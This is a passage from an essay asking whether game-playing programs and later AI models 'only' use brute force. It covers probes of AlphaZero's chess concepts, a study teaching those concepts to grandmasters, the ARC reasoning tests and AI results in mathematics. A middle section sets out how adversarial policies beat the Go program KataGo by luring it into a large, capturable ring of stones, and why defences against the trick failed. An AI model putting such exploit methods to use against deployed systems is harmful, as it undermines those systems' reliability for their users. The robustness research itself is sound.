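The researchers defined a concept as anything a formula can compute from a position. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others came from the evaluation function of an older version of Stockfish, which has separate scores for king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each concept they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network, to 100,000 positions from human games. They checked how well the sum matched the concept on 30,000 new positions.

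Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from its input or from a network with random weights. The probes worked poorly until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, then improved quickly.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the difference in the number of pieces. After 128,000 steps, the weights that worked best were close to the values that beginners learn and that Shannon used in his formula, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

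Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, while the version from 32,000 steps valued them well. In his view, the next version was better at king safety, and the one after that could predict which attacks would succeed. The measurements showed a similar order, with piece values learned first and king safety and mobility later.

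AlphaZero's choice of first moves, however, developed differently from that of human players. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they tried more openings over the centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all first moves alike and then narrowed its choice.

These results show that the network contains information about human concepts, but not that it uses them. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Most of the concepts appeared in the first half of the network, and much of what the later layers computed remained unexplained.

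Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero's network uses such concepts. They took 100 puzzle positions for each strategic theme and found a matching pattern in the network's internal numbers. When they slightly strengthened the pattern, the network solved more of the puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence of understanding, because it shows that the pattern affects which moves the network chooses.

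### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The same team also looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, in a study published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search, and looked for a pattern in the network's numbers that separated the preferred line from the others at every step.

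Most of these patterns were of little use, so the researchers kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each pattern, they chose a version that seldom found the right move in positions with that pattern, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games were not consistently better than human games for expressing them.

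Four leading grandmasters took part in the final test, among them Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
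| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, which makes up for the seemingly wasted move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four.

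The study is small, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although such players do that routinely. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out, but there was none. The reported precision also looks too high. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the total gain was 11 puzzles, with scores rising in eight cases, staying the same in three and falling in two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3.

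Even so, the study is some evidence that AlphaZero's knowledge, unlike a list of memorised positions, is general enough for people to apply to new ones. If understanding means having usable concepts, AlphaZero understands a good deal about chess, including some things that grandmasters did not.

### A strategy that beats KataGo

A concept should also work in unusual positions. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses AlphaZero's basic method and plays far better than any human in ordinary games, but it fails this test badly in one kind of position.

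In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker's training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

The attack exploits the rule for capturing stones. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures whole by filling the last empty point next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

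The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is otherwise a terrible player. *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. A novice can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat novices. Elo ratings cannot capture this circle because they represent each player's strength as a single number.

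People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the server KGS, without a computer's help. He even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) adds that other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have a similar weakness, and people have since beaten several of them the same way.

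### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that searched, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences.

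| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

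Each row shows a program's results against an attacker trained to beat it or a closely related program. The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already encountered, but not against new variants. People find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

The transformer was a test of one explanation of the flaw. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network had learned a simple method of judging groups from nearby stones. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network would have gained little by using its capacity to learn a more complicated method. KataGo's type of network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which would favour the simple method. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness.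 A mixed design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), resisted the attack better but was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct an error they all share.

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the attack's designers, said his team had started calling them "typically superhuman".

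The contest was also unequal, because the attacker could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A professional who lost to the same trick twice would probably not fall for it a third time, so the win rates are a poor comparison of strength. They do show a difference in how people and KataGo learn, since someone can explain the danger to a novice in a few sentences, while KataGo needed thousands of training games and still failed against variants of the attack.

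### What KataGo lacks

A player who understands how capture works can apply the rule to a group of any shape. If the player is unsure whether a ring of stones is safe, they can count the empty points next to it. KataGo's network judges the shapes that usually arise extremely well, but it does not seem to have a general concept of when a group is in danger.

The fault is in the program's judgement, not its search. The search follows the rules exactly, so it would register the capture in any line that reached it. But the network rates the ring as safe, so the search neglects the moves that would save it. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring, and found a clear difference in a few of the network's internal numbers from the 26th layer on. KataGo's later training had changed the same numbers. If KataGo won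 by brute force, 10 million simulations should have protected it from a trick that a novice can see.

The flaw shows that even an enormous number of wins is weak evidence that a program has any particular concept, because a rule of thumb that fails in one game in a thousand can produce almost the same record. KataGo may still understand something about Go. People can also have a concept and misapply it, and KataGo's failure with large rings is little evidence about its grasp of territory or of smaller groups. The evidence from AlphaZero's chess network also still counts.

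### From "mere search" to "mere pattern recognition"

AlphaGo was harder to dismiss as brute force, and critics began to object to the learning instead. In 2016 *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* argued that machines should build models of the world that support explanation and understanding, "rather than merely solving pattern recognition problems". The paper criticised machine learning in general and used AlphaGo as one example.

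Others kept the phrase "brute force" but changed its meaning. In *Deep Blue and Deep Learning*, published in February 2018, the technology writer Gil Press described deep neural networks as "brute force statistical analysis software". He was replying partly to Cade Metz, who had written in *Wired* in 2016 that with move 37 AlphaGo "proved it understands, or at least appears to mimic understanding". Press suggested that such astonishing moves might just have been a bug.

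A bug could explain a strange move, but not why this one did well in so many simulations and then helped win the game. Press's phrase also combines two different complaints. Deep Blue's critics objected that it used speed instead of knowledge, whereas AlphaGo acquired its knowledge through statistical training.

"Mere pattern recognition" describes the networks more accurately, but it is a strange reason to deny that they have intuition, since Simon held that a grandmaster's intuition consists of recognising patterns. McDermott's 1997 reply therefore applies even more directly to AlphaGo than to Deep Blue. Chase and Simon had found evidence that masters match the board against remembered patterns, as McDermott imagined, and AlphaGo's networks also learned what to look for from a vast number of positions. Anyone who calls this insight in a person but mere mechanism in a program needs to identify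 some further difference between them.

The word "merely" is also wrong for the complete program, because AlphaGo searches as well as recognising patterns, and without its search it would not have played move 37. Its critics complained that it recognises patterns without reasoning, whereas the earlier complaint about Deep Blue was that it searched without recognising them.

McDermott's reply does less to show that the programs understand the game, because it covers only methods that give the same results. KataGo's assessments of which groups are safe usually match a professional's, but it misjudges groups that form large rings, and even an amateur can see the mistake. A critic can therefore accept that KataGo has intuition, since human intuition makes mistakes too, and still deny that it has the human concept of a group.

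## "Only brute force" as a guide to what machines would do next

People who dismissed the computers' victories were often making a prediction as well as a judgement. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The program won by brute force.
2. Brute force works only in small, formal worlds such as board games.
3. So the win is poor evidence of what machines will do elsewhere.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) recalls that many chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs. When Deep Blue won, they said that brute-force search "may have won this time" but was not a general strategy.

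Deep Blue did owe its edge over Kasparov largely to speed, but "brute force" hardly describes AlphaZero. Even if a program did win by brute force, and brute force works only in formal worlds, no conclusion about machines in general would follow, because the limit applies only to that method. For example, we cannot infer from the fact that Deep Blue's search could never hold a conversation when a different kind of program will.

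### Why Deep Blue led nowhere else

The critics were right about Deep Blue itself, because its chips and evaluation features dealt only with chess. According to van Gelder, IBM said that the RS/6000 SP, the general-purpose computer that held the chips, would go on to run traffic control systems and internet applications. Those uses did not depend on the computer having played chess.

Van Gelder's distinction between formal intelligence and common sense explains why the chess program was no help. A search needs a list of the available moves, the exact result of each, and a way to tell who has won. Chess provides all three, but none is available for the weekly shopping, one of van Gelder's examples of what Deep Blue could not do.

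He drew the same contrast within logic. A computer can check a formal proof by following rules. But a great deal of evidence bears on whether lower tariffs would cause unemployment, and no procedure determines whether that conclusion follows from the evidence.

### Centuries to common sense

In 1997 van Gelder wrote that common sense "may well take centuries". Chess had taken decades longer than predicted and had turned out to be the easy problem. The conversation programs of the time were very poor, although Turing had predicted in 1950 that machines would converse fairly convincingly by the end of the century.

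His estimate also rested on the belief that nobody could build a machine that held conversations until scientists understood much better what an ordinary person knows and how people organise and use that knowledge. Engineers would then reproduce the same principles in a computer. David Levy similarly expected that Go programmers would need explanations from experts.

The assumption failed for conversation, van Gelder's main example of common sense, as it had for Go. Machines learned to converse in about 26 years. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody had to give them a theory of common sense first. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom had ChatGPT write the code for a website in 2023. People now talk to such models about almost anything,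 and the models can reply sensibly to "How are you doing?" or to a question about tariffs.

Common sense involves more than conversation. Van Gelder's shopper, for example, also has to get around a supermarket. In March 2026 Hassabis wrote that a truly general AI, which he still treated as a goal, would have to understand the physical world. Van Gelder was right to expect progress, and his date may prove closer for some kinds of common sense than it was for conversation.

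He also expected formal intelligence to arrive before the other kind. He agreed with an unnamed expert that the easy, formal part of artificial intelligence was almost over in 1997. But machines could converse fluently before they could do much original mathematics, which is as formal as chess. *OpenAI Model Overturns an 80-Year-Old Classic Conjecture*, a Chinese news report by Nan Boyi (2026), notes that the most advanced models were bad at basic mathematics until quite recently.

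### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton drew almost the opposite conclusion from the chess and Go matches. He argued that in 70 years of artificial intelligence research, the most effective methods had been general ones that could make use of more computation. Researchers tend to work as if the speed of their computers were fixed, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways left to improve a program. This helps at first and is satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, progress from hand-written knowledge levels off, and programs based on search or learning eventually overtake those that rely on such knowledge.

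Speech recognition was another of his examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some programs used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to programs that used hidden Markov models, the statistical method McDermott mentioned in 1997. In computer vision, researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and cylinders, but later had more success with networks that learned what to look for.

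Sutton grouped search with learning because both can turn very large amounts of computation into better results. On this view, a program's reliance on computation is no reason to discount it, because a method that improves with more computation will keep improving as computers do, wherever it can be applied.

In his notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen describes both search and learning as methods that use "brute force computation". This stretches the label to cover both Deep Blue and AlphaZero, although almost nothing in Deep Blue was useful for another game, while AlphaZero's method worked for three games.

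Go supports Sutton's argument better than chess does. Deep Blue's team spent most of the time before the 1997 match on hand-written chess knowledge, though Sutton described the machine as a simpler approach based on search. In Go, programs with almost no knowledge of the game overtook those with hand-written patterns, and AlphaGo Zero later overtook the versions of AlphaGo that had learned from human games.

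A critic can reply that AlphaGo Zero's designers built in knowledge too, including the rules, the tree search and the symmetries of the board. Sutton thought designers should build in only "meta-methods", which are ways of discovering things. Tree search fits that description, but he named symmetries among the things designers should leave out. AlphaZero left them out and still mastered Go, which supports his view.

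The rules are much harder to leave out. AlphaZero could search only because it could work out the exact position after any series of moves. A programmer can quickly write down the rules of Go, but nobody can write down the rules of a conversation. Sutton's examples from games therefore do not show that tree search would work in ordinary life. His case for learning is stronger, since language models learned to converse without such rules.

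The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson for problems that are close enough to search and learning and well suited to analysing very large amounts of data. This limit is sensible but hard to use for forecasting, because people often discover which problems are suitable only when a program solves them. Before 2016, for example, Levy would not have said that judging a Go position was a suitable problem.

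### What carried over from AlphaGo

The day before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Brundage listed results that would make him think its methods were more general. They included a program that reached a comparable level by self-play alone and superhuman play in other games using policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved both by the end of 2017.

Brundage also warned that research had so far produced mostly "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that this did not imply much progress towards general systems. AlphaZero fits this description well, since it needed a separate network for each game.

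In his retrospective for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis traced several later systems back to AlphaGo.

| System | Task | What Hassabis says it owes to AlphaGo | Result he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Evidence that AI could handle a vast number of possibilities | Structures for 200 million proteins |
| AlphaProof | Proving formal mathematical statements | AlphaZero's learning and search, combined with language models | Silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, together with AlphaGeometry 2 |
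| Gemini Deep Think | Mathematics, science and engineering | An approach "inspired by AlphaGo" | Gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad |
| AlphaEvolve | Finding better algorithms | A search through computer code instead of moves | A new way to multiply matrices |
| AI co-scientist | Suggesting scientific hypotheses | Principles of search and reasoning | A hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had reached independently |

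Hassabis runs the company that built these systems, and his account is imprecise in places. He writes that AlphaGo played "hundreds of thousands of games against itself", but the paper that introduced the program gives more than 30 million. He also credits AlphaZero with mastering any two-player game in which both players can see everything, but DeepMind's paper reports tests on three.

AlphaFold 2 has the weakest connection to AlphaGo's method, because it predicts a protein's shape with a neural network trained on known structures and neither plays against itself nor searches a game tree. AlphaProof has the strongest connection, because a proof in a formal language is a series of steps that a computer can check one by one, so a program can treat the steps as moves and a finished proof as a win.

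AlphaProof is consistent with the view that AlphaGo's kind of search needs a formal world. But formal worlds include much of mathematics, and a computer can also run code and measure how well it works, as AlphaEvolve does. People who classed chess with arithmetic and puzzles were right that these activities are all formal, but they underestimated how many difficult and valuable problems are formal too.

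### Brute force in a test of reasoning

In December 2024 the phrase came up again in an argument over ARC, a reasoning test designed by the computer scientist François Chollet. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People usually find the rule without any practice.

Programmers had already tried to solve the test by brute force. They gave a program a list of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or filling in a shape, and had it try one chain after another until one fitted all the examples. With 100 operations, there are 100 million chains of four, which a computer can get through, but a trillion chains of six. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, the best entry in a 2020 competition solved only 20% of the private tasks, and all the entries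 together solved 49%, mostly by this kind of search. Language models did much worse, with OpenAI's GPT-4o reaching only 5% in 2024.

OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% with six attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell commented online that solving the tasks "by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Chollet's explanation of o3 reminded him of how a brute-force chess computer might work.

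Mitchell soon corrected herself. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she explained that by "brute force" she had meant the huge number of attempts, but that "heuristic search" was a better name because a trained language model had generated each attempt intelligently. She compared o3 with AlphaGo, which also needed a lot of computation in both training and use, whereas Deep Blue needed it only during play.

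Chollet replied to the charge in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), arguing that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps much as AlphaZero searched through moves. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Mitchell quotes, thought that o3 might not search at all and might just be one language model writing out its answer. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, so people outside the company were calling it brute force without knowing its method.

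The scores mostly support Chollet. Using about 170 times as much computation added fewer than 12 percentage points, so most of o3's success did not come from the thousand extra attempts. But even one attempt used about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words). ARC Prize later estimated that each task cost $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. It had paid people about $5 per task.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that ARC lets a program try a great many possible solutions, while many other problems allow only one attempt or a few. This objection is more useful than calling o3 brute force, because it identifies the kind of task on which o3's method should fail.

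Chollet had already announced a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, and suspected that o3 would score under 30% on it. Its designers removed the tasks most open to brute force, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. (OpenAI had by then released a different version of o3 from the one that ARC Prize tested in December.)

That result suggested that o3's success had depended heavily on the original test. In March 2026 a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, reported that leading models still did much worse on the newer versions. It described adding more computation as "brute-force coverage" that was feasible but costly, and unlikely to be enough without new mechanisms. The same month ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, on which people could solve every task and the leading models scored under 1%.

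By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These scores don't show whether the survey was right that new mechanisms would be necessary, but they do show how quickly models can start to do well on a test that the previous year's methods failed.

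*Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) suggested a way to tell a real advance from a search that relies on heavy computation. If o3's approach was a breakthrough, later programs should be able to do the same tasks with orders of magnitude less computation. The amount of computation needed is a better standard than the score alone, since a high score can come from a better method or from more computation.

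### Mathematics in 2026

Some of the first AI results on the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős came from trying large numbers of them. Bloom's website lists more than a thousand. According to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team used Gemini to go through 700 open problems, and reported in January 2026 that it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved nine of 353 (about 2.5%), for a few hundred dollars per problem.

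A counterexample to the idea that AI could solve only easy or neglected problems came soon, on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a grid gives many such pairs and believed no other arrangement could do much better. The model found one that does, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

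Several people explained this success in terms that recall the discussion of Deep Blue. Nan reports Bloom's view that the model had persisted with directions that people would have judged not worth more time. OpenAI's researchers said it had tried many directions that seemed absurd. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that AI could now explore enormous spaces of ideas, but it was unclear whether it could match human leaps of insight. None of them called the result brute force, but Lee's contrast between exploration and insight resembles the one people drew between Deep Blue and Kasparov.

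Even a shortened version of the model's reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words, about the length of the first Harry Potter book. An exhaustive search of the ways to arrange points in a plane would be far longer, so the model must have been highly selective about which constructions to pursue, even if OpenAI had also made many failed attempts. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had written it. Human mathematicians then improved the proof considerably.

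A sceptic could still argue that a disproof suits a machine that tries many things, because it needs only one counterexample. Proving the conjecture would have meant ruling out every possible arrangement. One mathematician who contributed to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. The mathematician spent an evening considering that it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", before learning that the model had found a counterexample.

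Six months later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis describes how the prime numbers are distributed and covers infinitely many cases, so checking examples one by one could not have proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that this might be mathematics' "Move 37 moment".

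Critics objected mainly that people cannot understand the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight.

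Their argument is about the purpose of mathematics and would hold even if machines proved every open conjecture, so it gives no reason to expect machines to fail on the next problem. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped working on them because there was no longer any point.

### Whether a method transfers, and when the next task falls

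"It is only brute force" can lead to a good forecast when it prompts someone to ask what a method needs and whether the next task provides it. Alpha-beta search did not carry over to Go because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. The brute-force programs for ARC needed rules that could be built from a short chain of known operations, which made it clear which tasks to remove for ARC-AGI-2. AlphaZero's search needs exact rules and a clear result, which it can get from a proof checker but not from a conversation.

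The same reasoning can also predict success. Once mathematicians began writing proofs in languages such as Lean, mathematics met the requirements of AlphaZero's method. Someone who had dismissed AlphaZero as merely searching formal systems therefore had good reason to expect the method to work in mathematics.

The label "only brute force" is much less useful for predicting when machines will master a task, because another method may succeed first. Van Gelder correctly saw that Deep Blue's search could not produce conversation, but language models produced it by a different method. In his plan for Go, Hsu named almost the right year but the wrong method.

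Dismissing a win as brute force has also predicted later progress better at some times than at others. Anyone who expected Deep Blue's 1997 victory to lead quickly to successes elsewhere would have been disappointed, since no computer beat a top Go player for another 19 years. But on ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from o3's 3% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% in only 18 months. A forecaster who had looked only at how o3 worked could have explained its low score, but could not have told whether a program that would succeed was two years away or twenty.
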